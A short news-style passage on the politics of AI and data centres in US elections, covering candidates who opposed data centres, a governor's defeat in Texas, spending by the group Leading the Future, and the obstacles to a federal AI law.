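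Candidates who campaigned against data centres did well, but so did Democrats in general, in a year when voters were unhappy about prices and corruption. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, lost even though he had promised to stop issuing permits for data centres. Voters may not have believed him, or may have wanted him out for other reasons.

Some politicians seem to have concluded that opposing regulation is risky. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported the kind of state rules its donors oppose. A federal law will be much harder to get. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who has vowed never to "stifle" AI, could veto one that passed.
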